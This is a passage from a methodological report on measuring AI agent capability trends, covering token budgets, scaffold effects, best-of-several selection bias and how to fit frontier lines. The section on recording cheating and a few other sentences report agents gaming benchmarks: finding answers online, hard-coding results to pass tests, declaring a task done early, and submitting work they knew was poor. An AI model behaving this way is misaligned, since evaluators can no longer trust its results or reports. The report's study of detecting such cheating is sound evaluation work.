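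Repeated runs make it possible to tell pair effects from chance. HAL has few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate a three-way effect from random variation. SWE-bench Verified has some accidental repeats. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found five combinations of model and scaffold with more than one submission, and their scores differed by 13 to 116 tasks out of 500. In the largest case, a scaffold called epam-ai-run solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bulut finds that such repeats differ by more than measurement error can explain, so unrecorded changes probably account for part of the gap. Planned repeats with nothing changed would show how much is due to chance. Two attempts in most cells of the design and five in a few would be enough for a rough estimate.

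The rule for combining attempts also needs to stay the same. A system with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. If a scaffold makes five attempts and can recognise a successful one, its score belongs on a separate trend line from single-attempt scores.

### Budgets and the test for a binding limit

Evaluators set limits on tokens, steps, time or money because a stuck agent may otherwise carry on indefinitely. These limits can change the score a lot. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with coding agents in which an enforced token cap lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per solved task about twelvefold. A user might well accept that trade, but a forecaster who overlooked the cap would underestimate what the models can do.

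A plot of score against tokens shows whether the token limit is holding the score down. The evaluator runs the system with a generous limit and records how many tokens each successful run used. The simulated score at any smaller limit is the share of all runs that succeeded within it. If the curve is still rising at the generous limit, a higher one would probably raise the score. If the curve has been flat for the last doubling or two of tokens, the limit is having little effect on the score.

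| Budget (tokens) | System A, limit still binding | System B, limit no longer binding |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 million | 30% | 30% |
| 1 million | 38% | 38% |
| 2 million | 45% | 41% |
| 4 million (the limit) | 51% | 41% |

Those figures are invented, but *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark in which the workspace changes while the agent works, provides a real example. It ran five systems with budgets from 0.5 million to 16 million tokens. Each doubling up to 4 million added 0.79 to 2.67 points. The doubling to 8 million added 0.12 to 0.28 points, and the doubling to 16 million changed scores by −0.09 to +0.15 points.

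Counting how often runs hit the limit is a poorer test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit but gained almost nothing on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench from a much larger budget, because it spent the extra tokens on tasks it couldn't solve. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), by contrast, some agents that had exhausted a budget of 5 million tokens improved substantially once the researchers removed the limit. An agent in the same study failed for a reason unrelated to its budget. It saw the first 49 lines of a file with millions of entries, ignored a warning that the output was incomplete, answered those 49 and declared the task finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A log of how each run ended makes these cases easy to tell apart.

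The simulated curve is based on the assumption that an agent would have taken the same steps under a smaller budget. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* offers some support for this, since telling agents about the cap had no more effect than adding a meaningless sentence. But the experiment did not include frontier models, which may be better at planning around a limit. The curve also can't extend beyond the largest budget tested.

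A trend study needs to recheck its limits with each new model. A limit that never affected a 2024 model may cut short a 2026 model that reasons at length, and the trend line will then bend downwards for reasons unrelated to ability. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) allows 1,024 tokens per response and ends the run if a response is cut off. Its developers checked the cap against 9,841 successful runs, in which the median response was 152 tokens and the 99th percentile was 476. This is some reassurance, but the sample excludes every run that the cap ended. The developers note that the cap is tight where it also covers reasoning tokens, and they tested caps up to sixteen times as high.

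The same limit can also affect scaffolds differently. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found the 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, although chance could explain all but the largest gap in pass rate between scaffolds. With both models, OpenHands-SDK tended to hit the turn limit, while OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. A comparison under one tight limit would partly measure which scaffold is more efficient. To measure a trend in ability, it is better to raise the limit until it no longer constrains any system and to report the tokens used beside the score.

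A fixed dollar budget causes a different problem because prices fall. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release, so the same money bought five times as many tokens. Under a binding dollar limit, any gain from the extra tokens would look like progress in the model. Prices also differ between models at any one time. In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used 38.5 million tokens for $79 and Kimi K2.6 used 151.8 million for $89. Under a time limit, an agent may lose time to a busy server or a provider's rate limit.

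The cost of evaluations can bias a trend even when individual runs have no spending limit. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. Omissions like this affect expensive models, which are often the ones at the frontier. Giving these models a shorter test would be better than leaving them out.

### What to record

Public leaderboards often leave out details that an analyst needs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* audited the records for SWE-bench Verified in July 2026 and found one usable model tag on only 61 of 134 entries. The names were also inconsistent. Some entries had "claude-sonnet-4" and others "claude-4-sonnet", only some included a date suffix, and a few gave a web address instead of a model name. The researchers had to standardise the names by hand and work out the scaffold from each submission's title.

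A record that would support all the targets and comparisons in a trend needs roughly these fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, provider and reasoning-effort setting |
| Scaffold | Name, exact version and any local changes |
| Prompts and tools | Full text of the instructions and tool descriptions |
| Budget | Every limit, the tokens used and the prices on the day |
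| Attempts | Number per task and the rule for combining them |
| Results | Outcome of each attempt, how it ended, and the transcript |
| Cheating | What counts, how the evaluator looked for it, and how it affects the score |
| Dates | Release of the model, release of the scaffold, and the run |
| Test | Versions of the benchmark and the evaluation software |

The effort setting belongs in the run record because its effect is hard to predict. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The provider and run date matter because the same model name can refer to different weights. The same team found that some providers replace the weights behind a name without notice, and that resellers may supply a compressed version of the model.

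Zhang and colleagues propose the Harness Card, a standard for disclosing how a scaffold is set up. It has seven parts: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the logs contain), verification and governance (permissions and human approval). The card for the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment includes a limit of 50 steps, a 32,000-token cap on context, summaries of old steps, three tries after a tool failure, and a self-check. Readers can compare two cards to see where the scaffolds differ. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes scaffolds in finer detail, using 12 dimensions drawn from the source code of coding agents. The Harness Card's minimum fields do not include release dates or a run date, so anyone building a trend has to add them.

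Results for each task are much more useful than a total. They allow paired comparisons, adaptive tests and later corrections. If the evaluator also stores the reported score, checking it against the task results can reveal damaged files. Ten of the 22 submissions to SWE-bench's Multimodal track give only the number of solved tasks, so they allow none of these uses.

Evaluators need to decide beforehand how to score runs that produce no result. Suppose a system solves 300 of 500 tasks and the runs on 25 others crash. Its score is 60.0% if the crashes count as failures and 63.2% if the evaluator leaves them out. That difference could easily exceed the gap between two successive models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* recommends publishing the number of missing results beside the score.

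Evaluators also need a rule for handling cheating, and transcripts let them apply the same rule to old and new runs. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. On other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The search also showed that the official "few-shot" agent for τ-bench contained actual test examples, so the team dropped those runs, which it had already paid for. Hardy and colleagues still list a few-shot agent among their three scaffolds for τ-bench, so their figures for that benchmark warrant extra caution.

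### Running older models while they are available

Some of the most valuable runs must be done before a model is withdrawn, because missing them can leave a permanent gap in a best-found trend or a crossed analysis. When a provider announces a retirement date, evaluators should run the model in the current reference scaffold and in one or two of the best new ones. Models with downloadable weights carry less of this risk, provided the evaluator keeps a copy and doesn't depend on a hosted version.

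Scaffolds can also stop working. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, several of HAL's scaffolds broke. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that scaffolds can fail silently, which can make the model appear weak. Saving each scaffold with all the software it depends on helps, but it may still need repairs to work with a new model, and the record should list them.

Bulut suggests running every new model in a reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. Suppose six models and two scaffolds appear in a year. Running each model only in the scaffold of its own time requires six sets of runs. Adding the reference scaffold for all six models, and three older models in each new scaffold, brings the total to 18 sets. At 500 tasks per set, that is 9,000 runs instead of 3,000. The total falls to 4,250 if only one older model in each new scaffold is run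 on the full benchmark and the other ten extra sets use 25 chosen tasks each. The older models should cover a wide range of ability, because a scaffold that helps a strong model may do nothing for a weak one.

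## Running every model in one scaffold or each in its best

The reference scaffold in such a plan has to work with every model on the trend line, including models that don't exist yet. Designers have mostly handled this by leaving features out, as in the bash-only *mini-swe-agent*. SWE-bench's maintainers make general fixes to it and clarify the prompt where necessary, but they don't tune it to raise scores. The leaderboard shows the scaffold's release number beside each result, so an analyst can see which scores came from the same version.

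Terminus 2 also gives the model a single tool, an interactive session in the terminal program tmux. Harbor's *Terminus-2* explains that the model sends keystrokes to this session, so it can scroll through output, move around a menu with the arrow keys or open a second shell. Each reply from the model is a block of structured text with an analysis, a plan, the commands to send, and a field for declaring the task complete. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) says one reason for building a new scaffold was that products such as Codex and Claude Code do not run entirely on their own. Some of them often stop to ask the user for approval, which is sensible on someone's laptop but a problem in an unattended test. Despite its simple design, the original Terminus ranked second on the benchmark at its release, behind Claude Code.

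Epoch AI allows a little more variety in its own SWE-bench Verified runs. It gives models a shell, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style, because many developers have adopted these tools and they have changed little over several generations of models. In February 2026 it added newer versions of OpenAI's native tools for models released after GPT-5.1, so the tools now depend slightly on the model, though the loop is still the same for all of them.

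A scaffold of this kind can rank models well. Model effects that Bulut estimated from other scaffolds correlate at .95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. But a trend also requires accurate distances between models, and a fixed scaffold can distort those distances at either end of the trend line.

### Old models that can't use it, new models it holds back

METR's first time-horizon series shows the problem with old models. Most of the models ran in a basic scaffold called modular-public, which offered Python and bash commands and trimmed the history to fit the model's context window. To run a command, the model had to put it between two tags in angle brackets. The GPT-3 version that METR tested wrote lines like "python > import time" instead, even after a message reminded it of the format. It scored zero on HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from a minute to about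 30 hours, and on RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research engineering tasks. It got 65% on METR's shortest tasks, which take a single step and used a simple prompt with no agent loop. A zero from a model that can't write a valid command reveals little about whether it could have done the work. (GPT-3 would very likely have failed most of those tasks anyway.)

GPT-2 couldn't run in the scaffold because its context window was too short. Kwa and colleagues assigned it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, reasoning that the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero. Removing those zeros has a negligible effect on their results.

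OpenAI's first reasoning models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so METR ran o1-preview in a scaffold called duet and o1 in one called Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, propose three commands based on the plan and three that aren't based on it, and then score all six twice on a scale from −2 to 2. It then runs the command with the highest average score. METR's original series was therefore not entirely a fixed-scaffold trend, because it combined results from one main scaffold, two substitutes and a simple prompt for the shortest tasks with a set of scores assumed to be zero.

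These departures matter less if a scaffold helps all models about equally. Kwa and colleagues give an example with o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, in which the horizon would reach a month of work about 4.8 years after o1's release. If every horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. A scaffold that increasingly understates newer models would therefore distort a forecast much more than one that understates every model by the same factor.

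A reference scaffold can lower a new model's score for reasons unrelated to the agent loop. It often calls every model through a common API, which may lack features of the developer's own API. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API, while MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench.

### CORE-Bench and other large gaps

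CORE-Bench Hard requires an agent to reproduce results from a scientific paper, given the paper's code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran its models in CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed to make swapping models easy, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code. The team checked and got 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* has results for four Claude models, listed here in order of release:

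| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | about −9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

From the first model to the last, accuracy rises by 9 points in CORE-Agent and by 31 in Claude Code. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is a decline of 9 points in one scaffold and a gain of about 36 in the other. (Correcting the grading of eight tasks and dropping a ninth then raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%.)

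The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Either explanation would undermine the leaderboard's original assumption that models and scaffolds are loosely coupled, and the team began considering a search for scaffolds that suit particular models.

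Later results fit neither explanation neatly. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors and shortcuts in the benchmark, added ten tasks, and ran three models in three scaffolds each:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

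Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so the old instructions did not limit this stronger model, and its developer's own scaffold gave it no advantage. Opus 4.5's gap between scaffolds shrank from 36 points to under 8, with overlapping margins of error, so something about the earlier tasks or setup probably contributed to the original gap. Reasoning settings differ between some of the scaffolds, which complicates the comparison, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex and still shows a gap of almost 44 points.

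A scaffold can have this effect by changing the methods an agent uses. In the logs, GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in 62% of CORE-Agent runs and 3% of Claude Code runs. Reading the image worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had fallen back on the image after abandoning the code. When code broke, Codex runs tried to fix the fault directly 82% of the time and CORE-Agent runs 49%. Direct fixes succeeded in 95% of 269 cases, while rewriting the program from scratch succeeded in 68% of 59. Agents may resort to rewriting on harder tasks, but the difference in success rates was almost the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred.

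In one task run in CORE-Agent, a faulty link left the data folder empty for both models. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results, submitted a number from the wrong experiment and failed the task. Opus 4.6 noticed that the link pointed to another run's folder, repaired it and got the right answer.

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold can shift SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

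In PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours on one processor to train a small language model for a particular test. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, compared developers' own scaffolds with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models:

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 14.9 |
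| Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 17.3 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. A small model with no extra training scores 7.5, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved almost nothing in OpenCode. The other two differences are less certain. The results in the first column are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.4 to 4.5 points, while each OpenCode result comes from a single run. If OpenCode runs vary about as much, the 12-point gap for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is about four standard errors, and Gemini's 3-point gap is about one.

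### METR's test of its own scaffolds

Results like these have led people to suspect that METR's simple scaffolds understate what models can do. In February 2026, a METR researcher tested this by measuring Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR already had time horizons on the same tasks for Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and for GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code and Codex needed small changes, including messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left and retries for requests that timed out.

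The researcher then read transcripts from tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's scaffold, to check for technical faults. Some correct answers had failed because of stray spaces or line breaks, and these were rescored. A language model also searched all the runs for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the ones it flagged.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR compares two horizons using a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. METR had also tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had seen no major improvements.

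The products might have needed more tokens than their budgets allowed, which were 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off as it used more tokens, so the researcher ran it again with a budget of 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

METR lists other limits. The adapted versions of the products were rough, and extra prompting against giving up early might have helped them moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might suit Codex better, although the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. Preliminary measurements also suggested that, of METR's two scaffolds, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. For each model, the test therefore compared the better of the two scaffolds with a single product, which slightly favours METR's side.

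The result is also consistent with moderate differences. If a model's chance of success changes by 0.6 logits for each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, a scaffold that doubled the horizon would raise success from 50% to about 65% on tasks at the old horizon. That 15-point gain is as large as the biggest difference that Epoch AI reports on SWE-bench Verified. The same effect may seem large in percentage scores but modest compared with horizons that double every few months.

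### Are stronger models less sensitive?

If scaffolds mattered less as models improved, the problem would shrink with time. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter especially for weaker models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the idea on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that need web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools. Starace registered the predictions in advance, including one that the strongest models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds.

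This table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold:

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the prediction holds within the Claude family, where the gap between scaffolds falls from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. It fails on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, has the largest gap in the study, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater. The two models from other companies are less sensitive to the scaffold than any Claude model on these questions, so the developer seems to matter more than the model's strength.

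There are reasons to be cautious about the 28 points. The ReAct scaffold kept its original tools, a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor. Opus improved over ReAct by almost the same amount with each of the other two (1.20 and 1.29 on the logit scale), so the tools they share could explain most of the gain. The table also leaves out attempts that failed because Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. If these count as wrong answers, Opus's gap on the harder questions is 14 points. All five models also ran with reasoning switched off, though people would normally use it for hard questions.

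The smallest gaps may be just noise. The difference between the best and worst of several scores can't be negative, so it averages above zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. With three equal scaffolds and independent noise of 3 points in each score, the expected gap is about 5 points, close to GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from which limit ends a run. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scores about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2 under the standard time limits, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this gap disappears with up to 32 times as much time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5. Codex mostly made these models faster rather than enabling them to solve more tasks. METR's test gave agents generous token budgets and checked that more tokens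 made little difference, so greater efficiency would have mattered less there.

The degree of autonomy also matters, because companies build Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check on the work and answer questions, while METR's tasks run with nobody present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more "if you want". In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. Both products' elaborate prompts encourage to-do lists for long tasks, and METR's researcher suspected that this model tended not to reopen an item it had ticked off. These habits might do little harm when a person is watching.

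Different types of task call for different tools and habits. Agents can solve all the HCAST tasks by editing text through a shell, so a simple loop with a shell gives them nearly everything they need. CORE-Bench tasks can involve reading figures and installing old software, and GAIA questions often depend on how the agent searches the web. A scaffold can lead a model into a bad approach in more ways on these two benchmarks.

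Finally, the size of a gap depends on both scaffolds being compared. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 12 points higher on PostTrainBench with Codex than with OpenCode, yet METR saw no major improvement when it used Codex with the same model. METR used different tasks, but it also compared Codex with its own scaffolds, which were made for unattended agents. One of them, Triframe, uses extra computation to compare possible actions. The gap on PostTrainBench may therefore come more from OpenCode suiting this model badly than from Codex suiting it unusually well.

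A check on one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to another. The most useful check for a trend is to run three or four models of different ages in both the reference scaffold and their developers' own scaffolds, and see whether the gap changes with release date. If the gap stayed near 10 points, the reference scaffold would give scores that are too low but a slope that is about right. On CORE-Bench Hard the gaps were 14, −9, 18 and 36 points. They don't rise steadily, but the last one is large enough to make the CORE-Agent trend unreliable.

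### Tuning a scaffold for each model

The alternative is to look for a good scaffold for each model. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier. It also warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks hill-climbing, which means raising the test score without making the system more capable in general. A fair search needs separate development tasks, equal effort for each model and a fresh test set.

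1. Before seeing any scores, decide which scaffolds to start from, what the tuner may change, and how many versions each model gets. Include the reference scaffold as one of the starting points.
2. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set of similar difficulty. Keep closely related tasks together, since a prompt that helps with one crossword puzzle will probably help with the next.
3. Tune each model's scaffold on the development set alone, and keep a record of every version, including the failures.
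4. Choose the version with the best development score, then run it on the test set together with the reference scaffold.
5. Report both test scores. If the results lead to further changes, get new test tasks before reporting another score.

METR currently does something close to this. Its staff choose a scaffold using the development tasks, then run each task in a separate, larger test set six times. After these roughly 1,000 runs finish, they check for cheating and whether the agent had enough tokens. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

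Giving every model equal effort is the hardest part. In METR's original study, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received two to three weeks of an engineer's time, while the other models used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound and say that some models may be more capable than they appear. The effect can be large; Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. If early models received light elicitation and later ones heavy elicitation, the trend could show a lot of progress that did not come from the models.

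AI agents can now do much of the tuning, which makes effort easier to standardise because every model can have the same tuning agent with the same budget. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), a research agent starts from the *Terminus 2* scaffold and tries to improve it for GPT-5.5. The agent works only with a development portion of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and a separate portion with a similar mix of difficulty serves as the test. But tuning agents improve too, so if the 2027 models get a better tuner than the 2025 models had, the difference will appear as a gain on the trend line. Evaluators can avoid this by retuning the older models with the new tuner or by keeping the old tuner for every model.

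Small development sets make it hard to pick the best scaffold version reliably. The development portion in that example has 36 tasks, and the unmodified scaffold solved 21 of them, or 58%. If repeated attempts at a task have a correlation of 0.65, as in the earlier calculation, chance alone would move this score by about 5 points between identical runs. Someone who tries 20 equally good versions once each should expect the highest score to be about 9 points too high.

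### The bias from picking the best score

The same bias affects any trend that uses each model's highest score. Suppose that several scaffolds are equally good for a model, so that they all have the same true score *μ*, and that each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. The expected value of the highest of *n* scores is

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + \sigma\,e_n$$

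where *eₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For five scaffolds it is 1.16. With noise of 3 points, which is roughly the variation between identical runs on 100 tasks, the best score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The excess keeps growing with the number of scaffolds, though more and more slowly:

| Scaffolds tried | *eₙ* | Expected excess with noise of 3 points |
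|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

If every model gets five scaffolds and the noise stays the same, each score is 3.5 points too high and the slope is unaffected. But if evaluators try more scaffolds for newer models, the slope will be too steep. Suppose they try 2 scaffolds for a 2023 model, 5 for a 2024 model, 10 for a 2025 model and 20 for a 2026 model. Even if the models are equally capable and all the scaffolds equally good, the fitted line will rise by about 1.3 points a year. If the models really improve by 5 points a year, the measured improvement will be about 6.3.

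Real scaffolds do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation *τ* around the average, the expected lead of the best measured score over that average is

$$e_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and the genuine share of it is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²). With five scaffolds, a *τ* of 6 points and noise of 3, the expected lead is 7.8 points, of which 6.2 are genuine and 1.6 are luck. With a *τ* of 2 the lead is 4.2 points, and only 1.3 of them are genuine. Searching is most worthwhile when scaffolds differ a lot and the evaluator can measure each one precisely.

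Rerunning the winning scaffold on the same tasks and reporting only the new score removes the effect of luck in the first run, but not any advantage from fitting the scaffold to those tasks. The procedure above therefore ends with a fresh test set.

Picking the best scaffold separately for each task makes the bias much worse. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that a router that always sent each task to a scaffold that solved it would bring Opus 4.5 to 100% on the corrected CORE-Bench, and they take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. However, Opus 4.5 failed only 7, 7 and 4 of the 39 tasks in its three scaffolds. If those failures fell on tasks at random, the expected number of tasks failed in all three would be 0.13. Its results in CORE-Agent and OpenCode disagree on 12 tasks, and random failures would produce about 11.5 disagreements. The data are therefore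 just as consistent with luck, and telling the two explanations apart would require repeated runs of each combination of model and scaffold.

An analyst working from published scores usually can't rerun a model in its best scaffold, but can still compare models over the same number of scaffolds. Suppose a new model has scores of 60, 62, 66 and 70 in four scaffolds and an old model has scores in only two. The new model's scores form six possible pairs, and the higher scores of those pairs average 67.3. That average is the fair number to compare with the old model's best score, provided that the old model's two scaffolds were not already the best of a larger number tried.

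## Drawing the frontier: record results, top groups and averages

After scoring each model, an analyst has to decide which models to include in the trend line. Most published trends use only the leading models at each date, but definitions of "leading" differ, and the slope can depend on the definition.

### Five rules on one series

These scores are invented. They are points on a scale with no upper limit, and one model appears each quarter.

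| Model | Release | Score | Highest so far | Record at release | In the top two at release |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A | Jan 2025 | 20 | 20 | yes | yes |
| B | Apr 2025 | 18 | 20 | no | yes |
| C | Jul 2025 | 28 | 28 | yes | yes |
| D | Oct 2025 | 22 | 28 | no | yes |
| E | Jan 2026 | 34 | 34 | yes | yes |
| F | Apr 2026 | 20 | 34 | no | no |
| G | Jul 2026 | 43 | 43 | yes | yes |
| H | Oct 2026 | 38 | 43 | no | yes |

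The running maximum is the highest score up to a given date. If a model released at date $t_i$ scores $y_i$, then

$$M(t) = \max_{t_i \le t} y_i$$

The running maximum rises in steps and never falls, and it suits questions about when a given level first became available. A straight line fitted to its values at the eight release dates rises by 14.3 points a year. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* draws a running maximum through METR's time horizons for 26 models.

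A record regression fits a straight line to only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out, here A, C, E and G. Its slope of 15.0 points a year shows how fast the record score rises, so forecasters often extend the line to predict future records.

A top-*k* regression uses every model that ranked among the best *k* at its release. With *k* = 2, it adds B, D and H, and the slope is 13.5. This line describes the leading group and uses more data than a line through records alone. However, the first *k* models always qualify. B is in the top two only because there was just one model before it, and without B the slope falls to 12.4. It is better to start the line once the data include a reasonable number of earlier models.

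An upper-quantile line has a chosen share of the releases below it, such as 75%. For a 75% line, quantile regression minimises a total penalty in which a score above the line counts three times as much (75/25) as a score equally far below it. In the example, the line runs through A and G with a slope of 15.3. It describes strong models without depending on the best one, though eight scores are too few to fit it well.

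Finally, an ordinary regression through all eight releases describes the average model. Its line rises by 11.4 points a year, less than the other lines, mainly because F is so far behind the models around it.

### What a lucky score does

Now suppose that G was lucky and scored 53 instead of 43.

| Line | Slope with G at 43 | Slope with G at 53 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Running maximum | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| Record regression | 15.0 | 21.0 |
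| Top two at release | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 75% quantile | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| All releases | 11.4 | 13.8 |

The running maximum includes the error in both July and October, because H doesn't beat G. The record regression has only four points, and G is the last of them, where an error has the most effect on the slope. The quantile line barely moves. Once G is above that line, its distance from the line doesn't matter, so even a score of 60 would leave the slope at 16.0.

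Good luck also raises a running maximum more than bad luck lowers it. Ten extra points for G raise the final value by 10. If G had instead scored 10 points too low, H would have taken the record at 38, and the final value would have dropped by only 5. Good and bad luck therefore don't cancel out as they tend to in an average over many models. This upward bias resembles the one from picking each model's best scaffold, and it grows with the number of models close to the lead.

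A lucky record can also hide real progress. If the next model scores 48, it is 5 points better than G really is, but it is left out of the record regression because it doesn't beat G's score of 53.

The record regression also can't register a stall. If nothing beats G for another year, the slope of the running maximum falls from 14.3 to 9.5 points, while the slope of the record regression stays at 15.0 because there are no new records to add. Anyone who publishes a record regression should also give the time since the last record.

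### METR's record-setting models

METR fits its trend to models that were state of the art when they were released. Its first series of time horizons had 33 models, 17 of which METR counts as state of the art. Version 1.1 has 14 models, 11 of which METR counts as state of the art. The share rose from about half to nearly four fifths partly because METR did not re-run some models that had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend.

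Small differences in release dates can decide which models count as setting a record. In the first series, Claude Opus 4.1 had an estimated horizon of 114 minutes, just above the previous best of 109 for Grok 4. GPT-5 came out two days later and reached 138. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 three days earlier, Opus 4.1 would not have set a record. The 95% intervals are 56 to 215 minutes for Opus 4.1 and 48 to 235 for Grok 4, so it isn't clear that Opus 4.1's true horizon was longer than Grok 4's.

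Analysts also need a rule for choosing each model's release date. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first publicly announced the model. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose original versions were no longer available, they tested the closest substitutes and plotted the results at the original models' dates.

To estimate the uncertainty, they use a bootstrap with three levels. The procedure goes like this:

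1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real test. Some families will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw from the recorded runs.
4. Recalculate every model's horizon and the slope of the trend.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

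In the original study, this gave a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249 days, or about 19% either way. Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain. METR later estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 56 minutes, with an interval of 28 to 94 minutes.

The slope is better known than the levels because much of the error is common to all the models. Tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. If the test happens to include easy ones, every model's horizon comes out too long. We can write the estimated horizon of model *i*, in doublings, as

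$$\log_2 \hat h_i = \log_2 h_i + s + e_i$$

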